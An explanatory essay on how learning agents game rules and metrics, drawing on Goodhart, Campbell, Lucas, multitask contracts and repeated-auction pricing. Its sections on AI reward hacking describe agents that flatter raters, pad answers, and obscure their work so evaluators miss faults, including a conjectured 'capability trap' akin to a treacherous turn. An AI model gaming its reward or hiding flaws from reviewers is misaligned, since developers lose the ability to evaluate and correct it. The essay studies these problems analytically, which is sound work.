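# How long-horizon learning agents game institutional rules, and how gaming can be detected and corrected

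## Rules, proxies and agents that learn

Gaming, in economics, public administration and machine learning, means raising a measured quantity without serving the purpose of measuring it. A school games the league table when it drills its pupils in last year's exam questions. A program games its score when it collects points in a simulated race but never finishes. Both can do this without breaking a rule. Each field has its own terms for the problem, and the problem matters more now that institutions hand decisions to software that learns from rewards. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that most AI methods essentially optimise a metric, and that AI does this so efficiently that it increases the familiar hazards of relying on metrics.

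### A rule and an ambulance service

One can write a rule as a function that takes whatever the rule-maker can observe and returns a reward or a penalty. The rule-maker is the regulator, firm, platform or developer who writes and revises the rule. In an invented example, a health ministry's aim is for its ambulance service to keep people alive and spare them lasting injury. The ministry cannot observe which patients would have died under a slower or clumsier crew, but it has a log of call and arrival times, so it pays the service £10,000 for every percentage point of calls that a crew reaches within eight minutes. The share of calls reached within eight minutes is the proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for the aim.

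The service gets no credit for anything the log omits. A crew that arrives after seven minutes and fifty seconds gets full credit even if its defibrillator has a dead battery, while a crew that arrives ten seconds past the limit gets none even if it restarts a patient's heart. If the contract doesn't define "crew", the service could send a lone driver in a hatchback to meet the time limit. That would be a loophole, meaning conduct that complies with the text of the rule but defeats its aim.

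In 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced a model in which good things compete for limited resources, and proved that maximising a proxy that omits some of them drives each omitted one to its lowest possible value. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this does not always do harm, because the damage depends on how low that value is and on where things stood before. Neth works through a case with two goods, which can stand for speed (x) and care on arrival (y). The true value is x + y, and the budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best affordable point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A service that maximises speed alone ends with speed near 4.25 and care at zero. If it began with both at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it began with both at 2, the total rises slightly from 4. A ministry that can guarantee a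 decent minimum of care therefore risks much less by paying for speed.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each chose the measure of the money stock that had had the most stable relationship with national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measure each bank had chosen. That year Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) he calls this a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *What is Goodhart's Law?*,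 Steele (1999) adds that the regularities are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in force while the data were being collected, a point missing from Strathern's version.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, sets out his law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt the figure itself, and the more its use will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's police example shows both effects. Where superiors judged departments by the share of crimes solved, officers could corrupt the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They could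 also corrupt justice by rewarding a captured burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

When Robert Lucas wrote *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, forecasters described an economy by an equation of the form yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ), where next period's state depends on the present state y, on policy and other outside influences x, on random shocks ε, and on numbers θ that summarise how people behave. To compare policies, forecasters changed x and held θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ comes from people's best decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. If λ describes the policy rule, θ is really θ(λ), and a new rule changes it. For example, a surcharge on income tax that everyone knows to be temporary will cut spending by less than forecasts based on old data would imply, because households budget on the income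 they expect in the long run. Lucas added that responses become predictable only when people understand the new rule. When policy shifts without any announced pattern, people learn it slowly and unevenly, and an outside observer cannot forecast the result.

The three claims overlap but differ. Goodhart reported a pattern in data, Campbell described pressure on the people who produce the data, and Lucas derived a change in behaviour from the assumption that people choose well. Lucas's taxpayers change their behaviour without deceiving anyone. Goodhart has written that his law contains the core of Lucas's critique and is somewhat more general, because authorities that have set a target also want to show success and may ignore manipulation they notice. In the ambulance case, the ministry may therefore be reluctant to find out that the 90 per cent it announced is false.

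Goodhart later helped to put the idea into equations. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data and publishes it, after which people pay to alter what the formula observes. Their simplest case can be applied to the ambulances. Suppose that overstating the share by *a* points costs the service £2,500 × *a*² in staff time and risk. Each false point brings in £10,000, so the service overstates by two points, beyond which further overstating would cost more than it earns. It collects £20,000 that it has not earned and spends £10,000 to get it. A ministry that knows these costs can subtract £20,000 from every payment and so pay the correct amount. The service still overstates, because stopping would lose it £20,000 and save only £10,000. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as a trap in which everyone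 pays for manipulation that fools no one. The correction works only if the costs are known and the same for every service. They cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which agents differ and no adjustment removes the error.

### Four routes to a Goodhart effect

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy weakens its link to the aim. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They write the aim and the proxy as functions of the state of the world, G and M respectively, and begin with a regulator who accepts only states in which M exceeds a threshold.

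In the **regressional** case, M is G plus random noise, so choosing a high M selects for good luck as well as good performance. Suppose ambulance stations average 75 per cent and half of the variance between them in any month comes from weather, traffic and where people happen to fall ill. A station that scores 91 per cent this month should then score about 83 next month. Picking that station is still sensible, but the benefit is smaller than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

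**Extremal.** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail at extreme values. The ministry has data from districts that score between 60 and 80 per cent, where faster districts lose fewer patients, and it assumes the trend continues up to 99. The only districts that score 99 are dense city centres with a hospital every few streets, where saving another minute changes very little.

In the **causal** case, the rule-maker acts on the system and changes the relationship between M and G. Fast arrival and good survival may go together because both come from having enough trained crews. If the ministry fully staffs every district, survival may rise everywhere, but the remaining differences in arrival times mostly reflect road layout and no longer show which districts treat patients well. It would be worse if the ministry itself bought motorcycles whose riders carry no equipment, because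 that would raise M without changing G.

**Adversarial.** An agent with its own goals changes something that affects the measure but was constant when the rule-maker studied it. Manheim and Garrabrant's main example is the story, perhaps only a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, ambulance dispatchers who had always started the clock when they answered the telephone may start it when they assign a vehicle once money depends on the recorded time.

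Only the adversarial route is gaming in the strict sense, but the others can also produce a rising score and a flat death rate. A ministry that sees this pattern and accuses its dispatchers of gaming may be blaming them for something outside their control, such as the weather. Gaming is hard to detect largely because any test for it has to rule out these innocent mechanisms.

### Agents that learn from reward

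A learning agent is a person, firm or AI system that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it has received. For software, the clearest example is reinforcement learning. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training then makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely, without anyone having to show the program the right action. Dispatch software for the ambulances might observe where vehicles and callers are, send a vehicle, and receive 1 if it arrives within eight minutes and 0 if it does not. Those 1s and 0s are the only feedback the software gets in training, whereas a human dispatcher has a conscience and a professional reputation as well as the bonus. Thomas and Uminsky observe that in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, the measure is the target by definition.

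Engineers call the resulting failures reward hacking, which Neth defines as maximising a simplified reward function with unexpected and often undesirable results. TDWI (2026) recounts two often-told cases. A robot trained to move fast made itself very tall and fell over, which covered the distance sooner than walking, and a simulated racing boat circled to collect bonuses without completing the course. Thomas and Uminsky describe a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass its turn forever when passing was allowed. Reward hacking is gaming in which the agent is a trained program and the rule-maker is its developer. It requires no intent. In these cases, the program found a high-scoring behaviour by trial and error, and training made that behaviour more frequent.

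An agent's discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about later rewards. The agent values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so at γ = 0 only the present counts, and near 1 the distant future counts almost fully. Economists model people in the same way, as Lucas does for households that weigh future income. Suppose a false report would bring the service £100,000 this year, and closer inspection would then cost it £20,000 in every later year. At γ = 0.5 those later costs are worth £20,000 today, so the service cheats, but at γ = 0.9 they are worth £180,000 and it stays honest. Patience can also lead a service to game the rules. If software for reclassifying awkward calls cost £100,000 now and brought in £20,000 in every later year, the service would buy it at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5.

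### Three meanings of "long horizon"

An agent can have a long horizon because it plans within an episode, which is one complete run of a task, such as a night shift. Suppose a caller has already waited nine minutes, too long for the call to earn any reward. Dispatch software that counts rewards over the whole shift may hold the nearest vehicle back for a call that hasn't come in yet. Software that counted only the current call would gain nothing by waiting.

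Adapting to a rule over repeated encounters doesn't require planning far ahead. A manager who thinks only about this quarter's bonus can still try something new each quarter and keep whatever raised the payment. After ten years, the bonus scheme may be thoroughly gamed even though nobody in the service ever looked more than three months ahead. The long horizon here is the period of trial and error, so a low discount factor doesn't prevent this kind of gaming.

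Retraining on the results of deployment spreads the process across versions of a system. The firm that supplies the dispatch software trains each year's version on the previous year's logs. Those logs record calls with a late-started clock as successes, so the new version learns the practice and perhaps extends it. No single version has planned anything or operated under the rule more than once. The three processes should leave different traces: a present sacrifice for a later gain, a gradual drift after the rule came in, and a jump when a new version arrives. A test designed for one could easily miss the others.

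### Patches and diagnostics

When the ministry learns about the clock, it naturally responds with a patch, an amendment that forbids one observed way of gaming. The patch requires timing to begin when an operator answers the call. Patches are quick to make and easy to understand. But the service still earns £10,000 a point, so it may now take slightly longer to answer calls.

The alternative begins with an auditable diagnostic, a test for gaming that others can repeat because its inputs, computation and threshold are stated. For the ambulances, the inputs could be all arrival times in a quarter. The computation would divide the number of arrivals in the last thirty seconds before eight minutes by the number in the thirty seconds after. The threshold might be a ratio of 1.5, since traffic alone should not cause a sharp drop in arrivals at exactly eight minutes. Analysts have looked for such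 drops in real ambulance records. Neither an inspector's hunch nor a fraud score from software that only its vendor can examine would qualify as an auditable diagnostic. Campbell had something like this in mind when he asked for institutions that preserve objectivity. In Texarkana, where contractors were paid by their pupils' gains on a test, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had been teaching the answers.

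From a bad result, the ministry can infer that something is wrong near the limit, even if nobody has yet worked out how the service is cheating. It can then reduce the incentive to cheat, for instance by making the payment decline gradually with every minute of delay. This may not work, because a published ratio with consequences attached is another indicator in Campbell's sense, and a careful service could spread its false times to keep the ratio at 1.4. But small unannounced patches have the defect that Lucas identified, because nobody can forecast how people will respond to a rule whose next version they cannot foresee. It is still unsettled whether rule-makers facing agents that keep learning get conduct closer to their aims by correcting rules on the basis of auditable diagnostics or by closing each loophole as it appears.

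## How effort moves to what a rule measures

A rule can do harm even when nobody falsifies records or exploits loopholes. If a ministry pays ambulance crews for fast arrivals, a crew may spend more of its shift rehearsing fast departures and less of it checking equipment. Arrival times then really improve, but patients may fare no better.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem, partly to explain why employers who could pay for results so often pay a fixed wage. One of its examples is a bonus for teachers whose pupils do well in tests. Critics of such bonuses argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill basic skills. In the model, this can happen even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

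### Paying for one task among several

The agent in the model divides effort among several tasks at a private cost C, and the employer receives a benefit B that depends on the effort put into every task. The employer sees only noisy signals of effort and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The agent works at each task until one more unit of effort would cost as much as it earns. An unmeasured task earns nothing, so the agent does only as much of it as they would unpaid. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this amount is more than zero, because people take some pleasure in their work.

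With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the best rate is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the agent does more of it. The important term is C₁₂, which describes how much harder extra work on one task makes extra work on the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive, because they draw on the same energy, and complements if it is negative, because doing one makes the other easier.

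Suppose the tasks are speed and care, the measure has no noise, and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1. The best rate is then 1 − C₁₂. Suppose also that crews get satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either task. If rushing tires them, so that C₁₂ is 0.5, the ministry should pay 0.5, half of what speed is worth to it. That payment raises speed from 0.67 to 1.33 and cuts care from 0.67 to 0.33. But if a tidy, well-stocked vehicle helps crews both leave quickly and treat patients well, C₁₂ might be −0.5. The best rate is then 1.5, which raises speed from 2 to 4 and care from 2 to 3. A bonus for speed can therefore reduce care or improve it, and the ministry can't predict which from the arrival log alone. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and care is worth more than twice as much as speed, the best rate is negative, so the ministry should pay crews to slow down.

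Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous and attentive to detail. If the job is worthless without some courtesy and care, and the builder can move time freely between the two tasks, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all the time into punctuality. Under a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks, so the fixed wage is the better contract even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

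Besides weakening incentives, an employer can split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. It can also restrict what employees do with their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, with steady effort throughout, so it doesn't describe how an agent learns over time which tasks are rewarded.

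### The same model for AI agents

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multi-task model to AI agents trained on a score. The agent's output has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, brevity and candour about uncertainty, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The output's true value is a weighted sum of its quality on all N dimensions, with weight wᵢ on dimension i. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them, with diminishing returns on each.

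The agent behaves as if it were maximising the same sum with different weights. A share λ of its motivation, between 0 and 1, comes from the score, and the rest comes from aims that training has instilled. The effective weight is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on a measured dimension, where rᵢ is that dimension's weight in the score, and only (1 − λ)wᵢ on an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They do not claim that the agent computes this sum.

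Their Proposition 1 is that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions and that true value suffers. In the ideal allocation, the last unit of effort adds the same true value wherever it goes. The agent instead equalises these gains under its own effective weights. The ratio of its weight to the true weight is 1 − λ on unmeasured dimensions and higher on every measured one. If the agent gave an unmeasured dimension more than the ideal effort, it would also have to exceed the ideal on every measured dimension, and the total would exceed its budget. So unmeasured dimensions get less effort than the ideal, unless the ideal already gives them none. Since the ideal allocation is the only best one, any departure from it loses true value.

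In a numerical example, two dimensions are equally valued, and quality in each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Only the first dimension is measured, with a reward weight of 1. One unit of effort is divided between them in proportion to the squares of their effective weights. At λ = 0.5, these weights are 1 and 0.5, so effort splits four to one in favor of the measured dimension.

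| Share of motivation from the score (λ) | Effort on measured dimension | Effort on unmeasured dimension | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.894 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.09 |

From the top row to the bottom, the score rises by 41 per cent and true value falls by 23 per cent. Moving the first half of the agent's motivation to the score lowers true value by only 5 per cent, because the measured dimension also contributes to true value and effort on the unmeasured dimension falls only slightly at first.

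Wang and Huang divide each effective weight by the true weight to get a distortion index, which they propose using to predict where an agent will do too much or too little. If human raters prefer pleasant answers to correct ones, the score gives user satisfaction too much weight, and the index predicts flattery. If longer answers score better although the developer wants short ones, the index predicts padding. The index has its lowest value, 1 − λ, for all unmeasured dimensions.

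The index is useful for comparing dimensions, but Wang and Huang are wrong to also treat a value above 1 as too much effort and a value below 1 as too little. In the table's middle row, the measured dimension has an index of 1, yet its effort has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. If the reward weight is 0.5 instead of 1, the index falls to 0.75 and effort still rises, to 0.69. The dimension gains effort because the other one has an even lower index, 0.5. A developer who took 0.75 as a sign of neglect would increase the reward for a dimension that already gets too much effort.

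The reward weights may also be hard to obtain. In many AI systems the score comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Wang and Huang suggest calculating the weights from the network's gradients, or changing an answer and observing how the score changes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, gives a reason to prefer experiments to inspecting the network's parts. Nadaf ranked the internal components of two reward models by how much each appeared to add to the score, then swapped their activity between better and worse answers to measure each component's actual effect. Over about 695 pairs of answers for each model, the rank correlations between apparent contribution and measured effect were −0.26 and −0.03, so the ranking did not show which components affected the score most.

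### When measured and unmeasured quality go together

Wang and Huang's proof assumes that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation is finite, and that agents respond to evaluation, all of which are hard to deny. It also assumes that effort on one dimension does nothing for any other. Wang and Huang present their premises as ones that no alignment researcher should deny, but this last one is easy to dispute, because an agent that reasons more carefully to get its facts right may also write a more coherent answer. They acknowledge such links and say that the links weaken the distortion without removing it.

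In the numerical case, if each unit of measured quality also adds half a unit to the unmeasured quality, the loss of true value at λ = 0.5 falls from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. Some loss remains because the agent still favours the measured dimension more than it should.

In the ambulance example with complementary tasks, though, the bonus increased care. Crews in that example could choose to work harder, whereas Wang and Huang's agent always spends its whole budget, so a reward can only move its effort between tasks. Their model therefore leaves out the usual reason for offering a reward, which is to increase total effort. How well the model fits an AI system depends on whether that system's effort is fixed. A system with a fixed limit on the length of its answers has something close to a fixed budget. If training can teach it to reason for longer or check its work more often, a reward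 for one kind of quality may bring more of another. A developer can test for this by raising one reward weight and measuring a quality that the score omits.

### More tools, thinner coverage

Many AI agents now use tools such as web search, code execution and email. Wang and Huang argue that each new tool makes evaluation harder. They count one dimension of quality for the correct use of each tool and another for each pair of tools that interact. An agent with T tools therefore has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of pairs that interact. For example, a search tool may correctly return prices in dollars and a spreadsheet may correctly add them up, but the total is wrong if the report needs pounds.

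Each check has a minimum cost to build and maintain, so if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers must fall towards zero. Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and the budget pays for two checks per tool. Ten tools give 19 dimensions, and 20 checks cover them all. A hundred tools give 1,090 dimensions, and 200 checks cover 18 per cent of them. This part of Proposition 2 follows from its premises. Wang and Huang also make the empirical claim that budgets do grow this slowly, which they support by reasoning about engineering costs rather than with figures.

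Distortion need not grow as coverage shrinks, although they conclude that it must. Suppose there are a hundred equally valued dimensions, with square-root returns and λ = 0.5 as before, and a reward weight of 1 on each measured dimension. If the score covers fifty dimensions, the agent loses 5.1 per cent of true value. If it covers only one, the loss is 0.5 per cent, because that dimension draws four times as much effort as any other but still only 4 per cent of the total. The result reverses if the developer keeps the total reward weight at 100 however few dimensions the score covers. With all that weight on one dimension, the agent loses 80 per cent of true value. The harm therefore depends on both how much reward rests on each measured dimension and how many dimensions go unmeasured.

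A single score can cover every quality of a task if it responds to each in the right proportion. Wang and Huang argue that a single score carries only one dimension of information and so leaves everything else uncontrolled. But true value in their own model is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would make no mistakes. An evaluator who judges the whole task at once, without listing its dimensions, could in principle give each quality the right weight, but will give none to a problem they never notice, such as a dollar price in a column of pounds.

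Wang and Huang predict that agents with more tools game more, but they report no experiments. They propose testing this directly by giving the same model progressively larger sets of tools and measuring qualities that its evaluation ignores.

### Agents that weaken the evaluation

Up to this point the evaluation stays fixed and the agent adapts to it, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. In their Campbell regime, the agent also makes its work harder to evaluate. A coding agent might write a program so convoluted that reviewers miss its faults. More capable agents may do this without trying, because their work is more complicated.

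Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent below some threshold of capability does best to put all its effort into the work itself. Above the threshold, extra work adds so little reward that the agent gains more by obscuring the work. Around that point, greater capability could leave the developer worse off, which they call a capability trap. They relate it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their version, the agent's motives stay the same and only the relative rewards for working and obscuring change.

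They acknowledge that their argument for this is only partial. One gap is that it assumes the benefit of obscuring work grows with capability, while the objective in their propositions includes no such benefit. In that objective, every measured dimension adds to what the agent is maximising, so an agent would lose by hiding one from the evaluator. The conjecture needs a score that an agent can raise by confusing the evaluator. Such scores exist, as in Campbell's example of police departments that left complaints unrecorded, but a threshold in capability would need its own proof or an experiment.

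Without the conjecture, the model gives no reason to think that greater capability is harmful in itself. In the square-root case, quadrupling effort doubles true value at every λ. The loss in the table came from a change in what the agent cared about while its capability stayed the same.

### When more optimisation lowers true value

Whether optimizing a proxy harder eventually harms the goal depends partly on the proxy's errors. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, accept only cases whose score M exceeds a threshold. They define M as the goal G plus an error ξ and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises without limit.

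| Outcome | Expected goal among the selected cases | Correlation between score and goal among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below a level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

These terms are not yet standard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an earlier scheme based on correlation, in which the effect is weak if the correlation falls to zero and strong if it turns negative.

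If goal and error follow a joint normal distribution, and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign. Suppose the two are independent, and the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. Cases selected for very high scores then have a goal value of about 0.8 for every point of score. The score barely predicts which of those cases is best, but choosing them was still right. Without the condition on the variances, a large error that runs against the goal can make high scorers worse than average. With normal distributions, however, such a proxy correlates negatively with the goal from the start, and a rule-maker could see that in the data before adopting it.

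The outcome can be much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. When goal and error are independent and only the error has a heavy tail, the effect is weak, since most extreme scores are extreme errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi produce the strong effect by constructing a case in which large errors also tend to accompany low goal values. In one version, the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². The goal averages 1 over all cases but only about 0.0025 among those that score above 20, and doubling the threshold cuts that to a quarter. Something similar could happen to a ministry if the worst ambulance services also had the most to gain from inventing their figures.

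Their proofs cover only selection, with no agent trying to fool anyone, and they concern thresholds that rise without limit, whereas a percentage stops at 100. Still, they give a rule-maker reason to ask, before raising the stakes, how large the errors in the measure can get and who is likely to have the largest.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a geometric explanation for agents that learn by gradual improvement. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted by γ. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces in the space of these frequencies. Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function defines a direction in that space. The angle between the proxy's direction and the aim's direction measures how far the two disagree.

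In a two-dimensional example, a crew has nine hours to divide between speed, x, and care, y. The proxy is 2x + y and the aim is x + 2y, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Starting from zero hours, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of speed for every hour of care. Both totals rise until the nine hours run out at x = 6 and y = 3, where the proxy is 15 and the aim is 12. After that, the crew can raise the proxy only by moving hours from care to speed, which lowers the aim. When all nine hours go to speed, the proxy is 18 and the aim is 9. The angle is the same throughout, but pursuing the proxy lowers the aim only after the crew has no spare hours left.

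Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and aim. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector of weights, because beyond that point some aim within the angle θ would start to fall. For the crew, this threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit before the hours run out and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops training when the hours run out, which is the right moment. The rule still misses the best behaviour, which is nine hours of care with an aim of 18. It would also stop training at the same point if the true aim matched the proxy, even though further training would then only help.

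Karwowski and colleagues tested this on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and proxies. In 19.3 per cent of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The rule prevented every such fall, but using it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The rewards were drawn at random, so the 19.3 per cent does not estimate how often real rules fail. The researchers also knew the true angle, and if the limit on the angle is set too low, the rule can fail to prevent the harm.

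More recent methods monitor training for signs of trouble and don't need the angle. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), researchers stopped training a small language model when a detector signalled reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the results better than those of the usual safeguard, which penalizes a model for moving too far from its original version. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which ends training after an evaluation score falls a set number of times in a row and keeps the best earlier version. These methods depend on a signal separate from the reward, and that signal would stop being useful if developers also trained on it.

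*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the aim. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximising the same proxy can still improve on present performance. This danger from capability does not arise in Wang and Huang's propositions, because their agent can only divide a budget among things that are all worth having.

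Foresight seems to have mattered little in the small environments that Karwowski and colleagues tested. True reward fell only slightly further for agents with higher discount factors (a correlation of 0.07). But these agents faced a fixed reward and had no rule-maker whose next revision they could anticipate or influence.

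## What agents gain by planning over many periods

When a rule-maker revises a rule based on past results, an agent can gain by accepting a worse result today. Suppose the health ministry sets each year's target for the ambulance service at the share of calls it reached in time the year before. A service that could reach 85 per cent may stop at 80, because reaching 85 would raise the next year's target to 85. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman analysed in 1980 and Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed in 1985.

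A small example shows how patient a buyer must be to gain from refusing a good offer. The buyer values a good at 10 and can buy one unit in every period. The seller doesn't know this value and opens at a price of 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller infers that the good is worth more to the buyer and charges 9 from then on. If the buyer refuses, the seller charges 3 from then on. Buying gives a surplus of 4 now and 1 in every later period, while refusing gives nothing now and 7 in every later period.

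With a discount factor of γ, a surplus of 1 in every later period is worth γ/(1 − γ) today. The buyer gains more by refusing than by buying if 7γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 4 + γ/(1 − γ), which requires γ above 0.4. At γ = 0.9, buying is worth 13 and refusing is worth 63. The seller then earns 3 a period, half of what it would have earned by keeping the price at 6 without learning. If only one more period remained, γ would have to exceed 0.67 for refusing to be the better choice.

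### Pricing against a buyer who plans ahead

Websites sell advertising space in automated auctions, many of which attract only one bidder. In those auctions, the seller's revenue depends on its minimum price. Because the same advertiser may want thousands of page views a day, the seller can try to learn from past responses how much the advertiser values them. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, asked what happens when the advertiser knows this. In their model, the seller announces a pricing algorithm and uses it for T rounds, with prices and values between 0 and 1. The buyer studies the algorithm and chooses the strategy that maximizes its discounted surplus.

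Computer scientists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the revenue it loses compared with the best single price in hindsight. This measure misses revenue lost to a buyer who games the algorithm. If a buyer refuses every price above 0.05, a good learning algorithm soon charges 0.05, which is the best price in hindsight given those refusals. Amin and colleagues instead define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, one who accepts any price up to what the good is worth to them.

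Amin and colleagues' simplest algorithm, for a good whose value never changes, starts at a price of 1. It multiplies the price by a number β, slightly below 1, after every refusal and keeps it the same after every purchase. They prove that a buyer who has started to accept will never stop, so the buyer only has to decide how long to hold out. Waiting one more round costs the buyer that round's surplus but makes every later round slightly cheaper. In a long game, the buyer should wait until the price falls to v(1 − γ)/(1 − γβ), where v is the value of the good and γ is the buyer's discount factor.

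The table applies this formula to a 10,000-round game with a good worth 0.8, with β set at 100/101, as Amin and colleagues recommend for that length. The buyer's horizon is the sum of the discount factors over all rounds, which is close to 1/(1 − γ) in a long game.

| Discount factor (γ) | Buyer's horizon (rounds) | First price the buyer accepts | Revenue the seller loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1% |
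| 0.5 | 2 | 0.79 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.73 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 91% |

Amin and colleagues prove that the loss grows no faster than the buyer's horizon times √T. The guarantee is useful only if the horizon is much shorter than √T, which is 100 rounds here.

If the value of the good varies from round to round, the seller can use phases that double in length. In each phase the seller tries every price on a list for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie after the trial, because those answers affect no later price. A longer trial gives the seller better data and also makes the buyer lose more by lying, since the buyer must keep refusing goods that are worth buying. Random trial prices also increase the loss from lying. As the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains,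 the buyer loses little from a lie only when the price is close to the buyer's value, and random prices seldom are.

Later work greatly reduced the losses. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no algorithm in a broad family that includes the falling-price one can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √T. It then gives a better algorithm, designed to discourage the buyer from refusing prices below the good's value. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), the best algorithms for a fixed value have losses that grow only with log log T, as long as γ is below 1. As T goes from ten thousand to a hundred million, log log T rises only from 2.2 to 2.9. Much of the loss in the table therefore comes from a crude algorithm, and a seller who knows that buyers plan ahead can avoid that loss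 by using a better one.

### Why complete patience defeats every algorithm

No pricing algorithm can guarantee that the seller's average loss per round will approach zero against a buyer who does not discount. Amin and colleagues prove that, for every pricing algorithm, some distribution of values makes the strategic regret at least one-twelfth of the buyer's horizon. At γ = 0.99 this minimum is about 8 units of revenue, which hardly matters over 10,000 rounds. At γ = 1 the buyer's horizon is the whole game, so the minimum is 833 units over 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T.

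The proof turns the repeated game into a single sale. An imaginary intermediary asks the buyer to state a value, works out the best strategy for a buyer with that value, and plays all T rounds against the seller's algorithm. The intermediary then draws one round at random and applies its price and outcome to one real sale. A buyer who misstates their value gets a strategy designed for a different value, so buyers do best by telling the truth. Against a fully patient buyer, the algorithm's average revenue per round therefore equals the average revenue from this single sale.

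In a single sale, a seller cannot capture nearly the full value from every possible buyer. Someone who values the good at 0.8 can claim to value it at 0.2, so any bargain the seller offers to low-value buyers limits what it can charge the others. A seller who sells repeatedly can do better when the buyer discounts the future, because the buyer then cares mainly about the early rounds while the seller earns money in all of them.

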